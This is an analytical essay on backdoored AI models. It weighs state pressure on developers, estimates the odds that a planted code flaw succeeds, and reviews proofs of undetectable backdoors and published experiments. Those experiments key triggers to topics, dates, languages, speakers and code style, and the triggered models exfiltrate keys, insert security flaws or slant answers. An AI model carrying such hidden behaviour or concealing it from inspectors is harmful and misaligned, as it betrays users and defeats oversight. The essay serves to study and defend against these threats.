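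Lawyers disagreed about the reach of Article 7 in the case of the telecommunications company Huawei. In 2018 two lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun gave the US communications regulator an opinion supporting Huawei. They argued that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make equipment manufacturers install backdoors, and that it limits the duty to cooperate. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that written limits are a poor guide to what a company could refuse in practice, because the legal system does not effectively restrain the party and the government. If Clarke is right, the exact wording of Article 7 matters less than the dispute suggests, since the authorities could pressure a company without relying on it.

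A government's power over a company does not show that it uses that power to plant triggers. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models through large-scale distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But the companies stood to gain from distillation, whereas planting a trigger would put their business at risk for someone else's benefit. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes Chinese developers with varied commercial strategies, and state support that is substantial but not the only reason for their success.

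The government would also have to decide how many people to involve. With management's cooperation, it could use the company's data, computers and testers, and repeat the operation with every release. But more people would then know about the operation, including some with a strong financial interest in stopping it. Recruiting only one or two employees would limit how many people knew and keep management unaware. However, those employees might change jobs, or their colleagues might unknowingly weaken the trigger through later training.

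Once the company published the weights, the intelligence service could easily check that the planting had worked by downloading them and entering the trigger, without having to trust its source in the company. But it could not check the target's copy, which the target may have changed in ways the service doesn't know about.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose a developer wants to break into one particular organisation through a flaw in code that the model writes for that organisation. Five conditions must hold for this to work. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and each is the chance that a condition holds if all those above it do.

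| Condition | Illustrative chance | Increase in overall chance if certain |
|---|---|---|
| The target uses the model for the relevant code | 5% | 20 times |
| The trigger fires | 90% | 1.1 times |
| The behaviour outlasts changes to the model | 50% | 2 times |
| The flaw passes code review | 30% | 3.3 times |
| The planter finds the flaw and exploits it | 10% | 10 times |

The overall chance is

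0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.000675,

or about 1 in 1,500. Doubling any of the numbers that can double will double the result, so the factors with most room to change it are those furthest below 100 percent. Here that means whether the target uses the model at all, followed by whether the planter can find and exploit the flaw. The demonstrations mostly measure how reliably the trigger fires, and with these numbers a perfect trigger would improve the overall chance by only a ninth.

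Real values would vary greatly by target. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). For DeepSeek and those agencies, the first number should now be close to zero, unless a model is brought in under another name, as Moonshot's was in Cursor. Persistence varies widely between experiments. The 30 percent for code review may be too low for an organisation that relies on reviewers alone, since the flaws in Booz Allen's study passed standard code review and were caught only by security testing.

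The calculation also allows the planter just one attempt. Suppose instead that the target makes 50 requests that contain the trigger. If the target uses the model and the behaviour has survived, each request has a 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 2.7 percent chance of leading to a break-in. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.027)^50 ≈ 75%.

Multiplying by the chances of adoption and persistence gives an overall chance of about 1.9 percent, or 1 in 54. More requests can't raise it above 2.5 percent, because they don't help the planter if the target trained the behaviour away or never installed the model.

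Each extra flaw is also another chance for someone to become suspicious. If people recognise 2 percent of the flaws as deliberate, the chance that they recognise at least one over those 50 requests is about 60 percent. Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful because flaws from the same payload may look alike. A reviewer may miss all of them for the same reason, or catch one and then look for the rest.

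A planter could improve the odds by accepting any of 200 similar organisations as a target. With the same numbers, about five of them would use the model and keep the behaviour, and the planter could expect to break into three or four. But if each of the five has a 60 percent chance of recognising a flaw as deliberate, the chance that at least one does is about 99 percent. The planter might break in before that happens, but could not expect the trigger to stay secret.

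The most persuasive reply to the sceptics is therefore that a trigger could be worth planting for a few very valuable targets. A 1 in 54 chance is poor for most purposes, but an intelligence agency might accept it for access to a power grid, especially if planting the trigger costs almost nothing. The target may not even need to use the model. If a programmer uses it to maintain a software library that the target depends on, the flaw can reach the target in an ordinary update, and the planter can find it by reading the library's public source code.

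Sabotage that needs no flaw in the code does not have to meet the last two conditions. The chance for a single request rises to 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 2.25 percent, about 33 times higher than before. But the victim is much more likely to notice, so this kind of trigger is better suited to a single use in a crisis than to years of spying.

### The House committees' report

The investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere led to a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, in November 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen think models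 will be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

When the chairmen opened the investigation in April, they used stronger language, telling Airbnb that American companies adopting these models were importing "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

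Finding 5 is the closest of the report's five findings to the subject of planted triggers. The committees conclude that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the evidence includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, and an assessment that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. For an estimated $4,400, someone could cut that model's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

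Only the insecure code resembles a planted trigger. Zhipu's model is dangerous because of what people can openly make it do. The same is true of the DeepSeek model that the committees say helped an attacker breach several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. Much of the committees' case would hold even if no developer ever planted anything.

The comparison with Huawei is useful for understanding how a cheap foreign product can become expensive to replace. It is less useful for judging the risk of hidden control, because a manufacturer can service and update network equipment after selling it, while the developer of a downloaded model has no such access. Years of official warnings did not stop customers from buying Huawei equipment. A trigger that anyone could reproduce would be much stronger evidence than a warning, but its discovery might still do less commercial damage than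 the sceptics expect.

The committees make 12 recommendations, including a standard for recording where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions. If people obeyed the ban, it would lower the chance that the target uses the model, which is the most influential number in the worked example. A record of each model's origin would help enforce the ban against renamed copies.

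### Suspicion of American developers

The US government has made a related argument about an American company. In March 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's defence was similar to the sceptics' point that a developer has no channel back to a released model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand. The judges were divided at the hearing described in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", but Judge Gregory Katsas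 suggested setting the kill switch aside, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable. He also said that the military would soon need a newer model, so it made little difference whether the court focused on the current one.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25. Under the statute, a supply chain risk includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design to disrupt how it works. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented and would have limited the law to subversive acts that involve deception.

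A planted trigger would meet either definition, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so the ruling is not evidence that Claude contains hidden behaviour. The court did accept that a developer can create a risk through choices made before delivery, even if it has no access afterwards. The worry was that the model would refuse to do something, and a model can refuse without any connection to its developer.

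In August a federal judge in California had ruled the opposite way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding it unconstitutional retaliation. After losing the appeal in September, Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database also warned that versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code released between April and June contained a backdoor. According to AInauten's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'*, the complaint concerned a monitoring mechanism that could send information about a user's location and identity to remote servers without explicit consent. The database advised users to uninstall the affected versions or update to the latest one.

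The alleged backdoor was in the software on the user's computer, not in Claude's weights. It could report back over the internet, so someone monitoring the network could detect it, and Anthropic could remove it with an update. A developer that planted a trigger in downloadable weights would not have this connection to its users and could not remove the evidence from copies they had already downloaded.

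## The case that inspection can never clear a model

Cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a developer can plant a trigger in some kinds of model so that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect it. The sceptics' expectation that someone will eventually find a trigger in published weights is therefore not always justified.

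"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to build a loan-approval model. The bank checks the model's accuracy on test cases and finds nothing wrong. But the company has kept a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. The paper concludes that with any classifier from an untrusted developer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed".

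"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. It compares models from an honest training method with models from the planter's version of the same method. An inspector is any efficient algorithm A that examines a model and outputs 1 or 0. The trigger is undetectable if, for every such A, the difference

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(planted model) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c as n, roughly the length of the secret key, grows. An inspector with unlimited time could simply try every key, so the definition only covers inspectors whose running time is a polynomial in n.

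### A trigger that only one party can produce

The simplest construction uses digital signatures, which software companies rely on to show that an update comes from them. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer can use the secret key to compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

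The planter adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the planter has chosen. Otherwise, as on practically every input, it gives its ordinary answer. The model contains only the public key.

This model and the original give different answers only on inputs with a valid signature, so an efficient way to find such an input would also be an efficient way to forge a signature. Finding the trigger is therefore at least as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Even a simpler version without signatures is hard to trigger by chance, because an input has to pass n yes-or-no checks, and the probability that it does so by accident is 2^−n. With n = 128, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20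 chance of success.

A victim who finds one triggered input in their logs can't use it to create more. But entering the same input again would still trigger the payload, so the victim could show it to other people.

### What the 2022 proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results.

| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption | After seeing a triggered input, the inspector |
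|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any model | One-way functions exist | Cannot trigger new inputs |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier feature networks with one hidden layer | Certain lattice problems are hard | Can trigger any input |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard | Can trigger any input |

The black-box testing result in the first row relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on these functions too. The result applies to any kind of model, including language models, so someone who can only send prompts to a company's server can never rule out a signature trigger.

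Inspectors can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but without the secret key they still cannot find an input that sets off the payload. However, the construction does not hide its signature checker, and an inspector who found one inside a language model would have good reason to reject the model without triggering the payload. The checker can also be slow. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classifiers that worked but required significant computation.

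The two results for white-box testing are much stronger, because the inspector sees everything and still can't tell whether a trigger was planted, but they cover much simpler models. A random Fourier feature network has a first layer of fixed random weights, and only its output layer is trained. The planter draws the first layer from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For random ReLU networks, which use a different function in the hidden layer, the inspector would have to find a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of very noisy data.

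Khilar objects that these proofs assume a planter who constructs the weights directly. That is only partly right, because in the white-box proofs the planter follows the honest training method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. These models differ from a language model in that training never changes their first layer. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the Fourier construction into working code, but for the same simple kind of network.

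An undetectable trigger may also give its planter no advantage over anyone else. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that in the Fourier network, someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as powerful as the planter's.

### Deeper networks and language models

The white-box proofs are hard to extend to ordinary deep networks because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proofs work for networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, which gives the inspector something definite to compare a suspect model with.

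Bogdanov and colleagues get around this by making the first layer a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and letting the developer train the rest. Their proof covers deep networks whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, no test, even one with unlimited computing power, can distinguish planted models from honestly trained ones with an advantage of more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000-fold compression, that limit is about 1 percent.

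The planter can take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. This could get a forbidden item past a filter, but making a model write insecure code on request would require much more. Language models also don't meet the first condition, because developers normally train the first layer along with the others.

Other researchers have started from realistic image classifiers, but their guarantees are weaker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gives a proof for already-trained classifiers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the "clean" model in that proof is the trained model with random noise added to its weights, which an honest developer wouldn't release. Their own method works on two standard designs, including a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design behind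 most language models to images. They conjecture, but do not prove, that inspectors cannot detect the backdoors it plants.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) contains the most ambitious result for language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs a scrambled copy came from, provided the two are the same size and always behave identically. The developer's model would contain both an honest and a malicious language model, and a secret message in the prompt would switch between them. After scrambling, no efficient inspector could tell it from a scrambled honest model, even with all the weights.

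Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and this proof needs three things that developers don't have or don't do. First, it needs a kind of obfuscation that exists in theory but is far too slow to use on a real model. Second, the planter needs a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary text, which the researchers assume without building one. Third, honest developers would have to obfuscate their models too, or the obfuscation itself would give the planter away. Open-weight developers have little reason to do this, because users want weights that they can fine-tune and compress.

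In 2024, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient inspector can find an input that triggers the payload, even with access to the weights, but the construction doesn't fully hide its presence. None of this work proves that a trigger can be undetectable to white-box inspection in a language model trained in the ordinary way.

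### Whether ordinary training can plant such a trigger

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that triggers planted in one common way can never be as secret as a cryptographic signature. The proof covers triggers that a model learns only from labelled examples, some pairing the trigger with the planter's chosen response and others pairing trigger-free input with a normal response.

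If this training succeeds, the planter has turned a set of examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the planted model misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of the others, the defender's version has an overall error rate of at most the larger of ε₀ and ε₁. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature is, neither the defender's model nor the planter's can learn it.

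Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned a trigger that depended on a single secret position in the input, and the defender could reconstruct it. When recognising the trigger required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance.

The result is less reassuring for inspectors than it may sound. The defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which an inspector normally doesn't have. The theorem also covers working out the trigger's rule, not noticing that a trigger exists. And it leaves out a planter who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training, both of which a developer can do.

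If a developer plants a trigger through ordinary training examples, others could in principle learn it. To use a signature trigger instead, the developer has to build the signature checker into the weights, and nobody has yet shown how to do that in a practical language model without leaving something for an inspector to find.

### When defenders can win

Defenders have theorems of their own. Because an inspector may be unable to tell whether a model has a trigger at all, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. They describe it as a game:

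1. The attacker chooses an honest function f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker produces an altered function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, along with a full description of the function, and has to say which.

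With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor, and never less than one half. VC measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then takes a vote of their outputs on the input in question. If the altered behaviour is rare, most of the samples won't contain it, so the vote will usually give the unaltered answer.

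A rare trigger is therefore easier to catch in use, even though it is harder to find by testing. But this guarantee is very weak for a large model. If the model's VC dimension were, say, 10 billion, the trigger would have to alter behaviour on far fewer than one in 10 billion inputs for the defender to be confident of catching it.

Defence is harder under realistic computing limits. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. But they also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class that includes almost anything a computer can do in reasonable time. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits used in this proof, but that trained networks may well be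 obscure in a looser sense.

The game also uses a randomly chosen trigger, which helps the defender. A real developer would choose its own trigger, and the researchers say allowing this would make an undetectable trigger too easy to insert. Their defences therefore do not directly apply to a developer who designs a model around a trigger from the start.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

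*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares cleaning a model without looking for a trigger to washing your hands, which removes germs without your needing to know whether any were there.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers (in arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock) but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the results. The random number cancels out. All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³ ≈ 0.61), so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common result. After 101 repetitions, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 percent or less. Whoever made the program can't target a particular sum, because the user never asks for it directly.

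The researchers prove similar results for models that predict quantities that follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no functions. In the basic linear case, the user needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the method magnifies small errors. With 1,000 input variables, the suspect model's error on most inputs must be no more than 1/20,000 of the error the user will accept in the final answer.

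These guarantees hold even if the developer is dishonest. They require only that the model be accurate on average, which the user can confirm with a modest number of test cases, and that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The second requirement is the obstacle for language models. Someone who knows two points on a straight line can work out a third, but no known formula gives the right patch for one program from the patches for two random others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

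Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues studied a different cleaning method, which adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It works only if the defender knows how much a triggered input can differ from an ordinary one, and a planter who knows how much noise the defender will add can prepare for it. They also proved that further training does not necessarily remove a signature trigger.

### A trigger that fires by itself

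A signature trigger stays secret because nobody produces a valid signature by accident. For the same reason, the payload will never appear unless someone with the secret key gets a signed input to the model. This is easy for the loan company, because its customers submit the inputs themselves, but a developer whose model runs on a stranger's private network may have no way to do it. If the model is an agent that reads web pages or emails, the developer might reach it through those, unless the network has no outside connection. The signed input may also stay in the target's records.

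Triggers such as Mada's Linux kernel code need no delivery, because the target supplies them in the course of its work. But a tester can supply them too. Let q be the share of a tester's prompts that contain the trigger, and r the chance that the tester recognises the payload when it appears. Assuming a reliable trigger and independent prompts, the chance of catching it at least once in N prompts is

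1 − (1 − q × r)^N.

For a signature trigger, q is practically zero for everyone without the key, including the target. For a trigger keyed to one customer, q may be tiny for most testers but can't be tiny for that customer, or the trigger would be useless. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 percent of the customer's prompts and the customer recognises 5 percent of payloads. The customer would have a 39 percent chance of catching it in 1,000 prompts and a 95 percent chance in 6,000. An outside tester with the same recognition rate, whose prompts contained the trigger one time in a million, would need about 60 million prompts for a 95 percent chance.

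Hiding the condition inside the weights would not stop testers from guessing it. Combining a million organisation names with 100 typical tasks gives 100 million prompts, which is a lot to test but possible. A 128-bit key, by comparison, has more than 10^38 possible values, too many to test. A narrower condition is harder to guess, but the target doesn't have to guess it, because its ordinary work meets the condition.

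A developer can't plant a trigger that fires unaided on a target and also guarantee that the target will never detect it, unless the target cannot recognise the payload. The circuits in Christiano and colleagues' proof show that this exception is possible in principle. Their honest function gives answers that look random, so nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Even with the triggering input and a complete description of the circuit, the defender does hardly better than guessing.

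Real payloads could come close to this if each one looks like an ordinary mistake. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax agency that uses a model to decide which returns to audit, where the model's developer has included a secret blacklist. If the list had 1,000 names among 150 million taxpayers (invented figures), a random sample of 10,000 returns would have only about a 6 percent chance of including anyone on it. Even if the sample did include someone, one unnecessary audit would look like a normal error. People on the list might notice a pattern if they compared experiences. A company could look for signs that it is a target by running the same coding tasks with and without its name and comparing the number of flaws.

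A self-firing trigger can therefore be very hard to find in practice, especially for people who aren't its target. But the signature proof does not cover it, so a developer would be relying on testers to ask the wrong questions or overlook the answers.

### What would settle the question

A proof that inspection can never clear an ordinary language model would first have to describe the weights that standard training produces. It would then have to show that a developer can plant a useful trigger without changing those weights in any way that an efficient inspector could detect. Eggen and colleagues reduce their own case to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights, which they conjecture nobody can do in practice. Proving this for a language model with a harmful trigger would strongly support the position.

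A refutation would be an efficient method that takes the weights of any model trained in the standard way and finds the trigger or shows that there isn't one. It would have to work even if the developer knew the method in advance. A high detection rate on triggers planted by researchers would not be enough, because a developer could choose a kind of trigger the researchers had not tried. A smaller step would be to extend Kaneko's theorem by showing how to get examples of triggered inputs from the weights alone.

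Checking the training process could avoid some of these difficulties. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. Producing such a proof currently takes much more computation than the training itself. The proof would also establish only that the developer followed the agreed procedure, so a developer that chose the data could still have planted the trigger in it.

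## Triggers keyed to identity, language, region or topic

A trigger that works without a message from the planter has to recognise its target from the target's ordinary work. Mada's models did this for Linux kernel code, but a large and distinctive codebase is easy to recognise. A developer or a government might prefer to target one company, speakers of one language, people in one country, or anyone who asks about a certain subject. Published experiments suggest that a model can pick out a topic or a large group of users fairly reliably. There is much less evidence that it could pick out one organisation among millions of users.

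### What a prompt reveals

A model usually receives more than the user's question. A company that builds a product on a model writes a system prompt, which often names the company and describes its customers. A coding agent reads file paths that may contain a username or project name, and source files with copyright notices and internal library names. Many agents receive the date and time, and the time zone narrows down where the user is. Language, spelling and the layout of code narrow it further. Some agents also store information about the user. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers planted semantic triggers that made agents look up this stored information and send it out disguised as an ordinary search.

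Most of these clues are weak on their own. If they are independent, they combine as

odds after the clues = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …

where each r is how many times more common a clue is in the target's prompts than in everyone else's. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 comes from the target. Suppose also that the target's language is 20 times as common in its prompts as elsewhere, its time zone 10 times and its code layout 5 times (all invented figures). Together the clues multiply the odds by 1,000, to about 1 in 100. A model that fired on this combination would still be wrong about 99 percent of the time. The real figure would probably be worse, because people who share a language often share a time zone too.

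A company's name in the system prompt is much stronger evidence. If it were a million times as common in the target's prompts as elsewhere, it would raise the odds to 10 to 1 by itself. But a name is close to a fixed-token trigger, which a company can test for by changing the name.

### Topics

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used topics as triggers. Whenever the chosen topic comes up, the model follows a "virtual prompt", an instruction that nobody typed. The researchers trained Alpaca, an early model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about Joe Biden as if each one ended with a request for a subtly more negative tone. On 200 test questions about Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0 to 44.5 percent. With OpenAI as the topic, it rose from 6 to 72 percent, and with abortion, from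 10 to 32 percent.

A slant is harder to count than a fixed line of code, and the virtual prompt called for it only "when appropriate", so these rates are not directly comparable with the 100 percent that Mada reported. The OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers was negative about Biden 44 percent of the time when given the same instruction openly, so Alpaca had learned the behaviour about as well as that model could perform it.

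The average quality rating of Alpaca's answers to general questions hardly changed, falling from 5.1 to 5.0 out of 10. On questions about Biden it fell from 7.3 to 5.3, so a tester with the original model could have noticed a problem with that topic. Someone reading a single answer would have had more trouble, since Yan and colleagues examined the answers themselves and found the bias hard to identify without looking things up.

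Their main scenario is an outsider poisoning the training data, but they mention that the developer could be the attacker. A developer could get a similar slant by adding an explicit instruction to the system prompt, but users sometimes extract system prompts, and anyone who reviews the logs would see the instruction.

Das and colleagues studied the case where a model's builder plants the trigger, and ran more than 1,000 evaluations of fixed-token and semantic triggers. Semantic triggers were generally better at making a model negative about a subject. It was hard to make the model positive with either type, which would limit their use for flattering a government or a product.

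A topic trigger suits propaganda because the planter doesn't need to know who is asking. For the same reason, the trigger also activates when journalists or safety testers ask about the topic, even though the planter would rather avoid them.

### Dates and world events

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used the year as a trigger in an agent with 4 billion parameters. The agent handled routine programming requests by running terminal commands. When its system prompt gave a date in 2026, it also sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. The attack succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on average. With dates from 2015 to 2025, the payload appeared an average of 0.7 percent of the time.

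That average covers 21 settings of the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The worst rate was 2.2 percent, or about two prompts in a test set of roughly 100, at a low temperature. Low temperatures are common in coding tools because they make output more predictable, so a planter could not rely on the average.

The tests also leave it unclear which condition triggers the model. All the untriggered dates came before 2026, so a model that had learned "the year is 2026" would get the same score as one that had learned "the year is later than 2025". Only the second model would still be triggered in 2027.

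The altered model scored lower on some standard benchmarks, falling from 81 to 75 percent on a test of general knowledge and from 81 to 57 percent on a test of truthfulness. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that a drop in truthfulness could be a warning sign. But they had no comparison model trained on the same conversations without the payload, so the narrow training may have caused the lower scores even without a trigger.

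Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* models, which also responded to the year, wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when triggered, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Even without a stated date, a model may recognise that an event was not in its training data. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project in which researchers planted triggers that activated hidden behaviour when models read news headlines from after their training data ended. The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish past events from future ones with 90 percent accuracy. That figure applies to the probes rather than the triggers, but a trigger that misclassified one headline in ten would soon attract attention.

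A trigger that depends on the date is useful for getting past tests before release, since testers don't have future headlines. They could invent some, but these might not have the same effect. However, a date doesn't single out particular users. Once it arrives, the condition holds for everyone whose software gives the model the date, including researchers who still have a copy of the weights.

### Language and region

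*BadLingual* (2025) uses the language of the prompt as the trigger, so that only people who write in that language activate the payload. The paper presents this as a way to target groups of speakers "precisely".

A model can recognise a language from a sentence or two, so it should seldom mistake one for another. But a trigger keyed to language detects the language of the prompt, which may not match the writer's country. Programmers in many countries write to coding models in English, so a trigger keyed to their own language would miss much of their work. It would also fire on emigrants, students and translators who write in that language. A prompt in Spanish, an official language in about 20 countries, is weak evidence of which government or company is using the model. A prompt in Icelandic is stronger evidence, because most Icelandic speakers live in one country.

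The planter would also have to check that the behaviour stays within the chosen language. Models often apply in one language what they learned in another, so the hidden behaviour could also appear in other languages.

None of these experiments used a country or region as the trigger, so the evidence for regional triggers is indirect. The results for languages and dates suggest that a model could learn to respond to a time zone, a currency or a local spelling, but they don't show how reliably it would distinguish a country from its neighbours. The time zone could also indicate the wrong country if a company runs its servers abroad.

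### Users and organisations

The most direct test of identity as a trigger is *You Are the Trigger* (2026), in which researchers fine-tuned speech models to behave differently when a chosen person was speaking and normally for everyone else. This worked with Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, and with language models that take audio directly. An altered transcription model could change the speaker's words before another system read them. The researchers note that speech models can retain information about who is speaking even when the task doesn't require it.

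A voice carries far more information about identity than a short typed request does. No published experiment seems to have trained a text model to fire only for one named user or organisation. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) comes closer to a test with text, because its assistant infers from the query whether the user is a programmer and acts accordingly, although that category includes millions of people.

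Booz Allen and others have tested released models by varying who the user appears to be. They looked for differences in behaviour without knowing whether anyone had planted them, so their results can't show how precise a deliberate trigger would be.

### Coding style

In *Poison with Style*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed numbers for a trigger in people's ordinary work. Their trigger is the layout of Python code. Many programmers use a formatter, a program that rearranges spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. Someone who uses the right formatter supplies the trigger with every request, without typing anything unusual. The researchers surveyed the 100 most popular Python repositories and found that 68 percent of those they counted enforce a style on contributions.

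The researchers altered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to write a chosen type of security flaw when the surrounding code followed the style of the Yapf formatter. They made a separate version for each of five flaws and counted the flaws with an automatic scanner. The table gives the share of completions that contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Generated code, trigger present | Relevant real code, trigger present | General real code, trigger present | Relevant real code, no trigger (original model in brackets) |
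|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 94.9% | 90.9% | 46.8% | 5.8% (3.4%) |
| Access to forbidden files | 87.6% | 64.8% | 29.8% | 5.4% (5.2%) |
| Running injected system commands | 93.0% | 80.9% | 30.8% | 3.6% (0.0%) |
| Running injected web scripts | 94.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 9.5% (1.2%) |
| Running injected database commands | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% (3.0%) |

The paper's headline figure of 95 percent is for the first flaw on generated code, which resembles the training material. The rate was almost as high on real scripts whose task allows the flaw. It was about half as high on 1,000 general scripts, probably in part because many of them had no natural place for the flaw. For database commands, the attack hardly worked on general scripts.

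These results partly fill the gap left by Mada's harmless marker, because the payload is a real class of flaw that the model has to fit into different programs. But the researchers used the same scanner to label the training examples and to judge the results, and they did not try to exploit the flaws, so some of the flaws may match a pattern the scanner looks for without being exploitable.

The abstract reports a loss of under 5 percent on two coding benchmarks, but the detailed results for the same model show larger drops, from 85.4 to 80.0 percent on one and from 90.5 to 83.6 percent on the other. The version that wrote database flaws lost 11.6 points on the first benchmark. A planter with more resources might avoid these losses, but a user who compared this model with the original would have reason to be suspicious.

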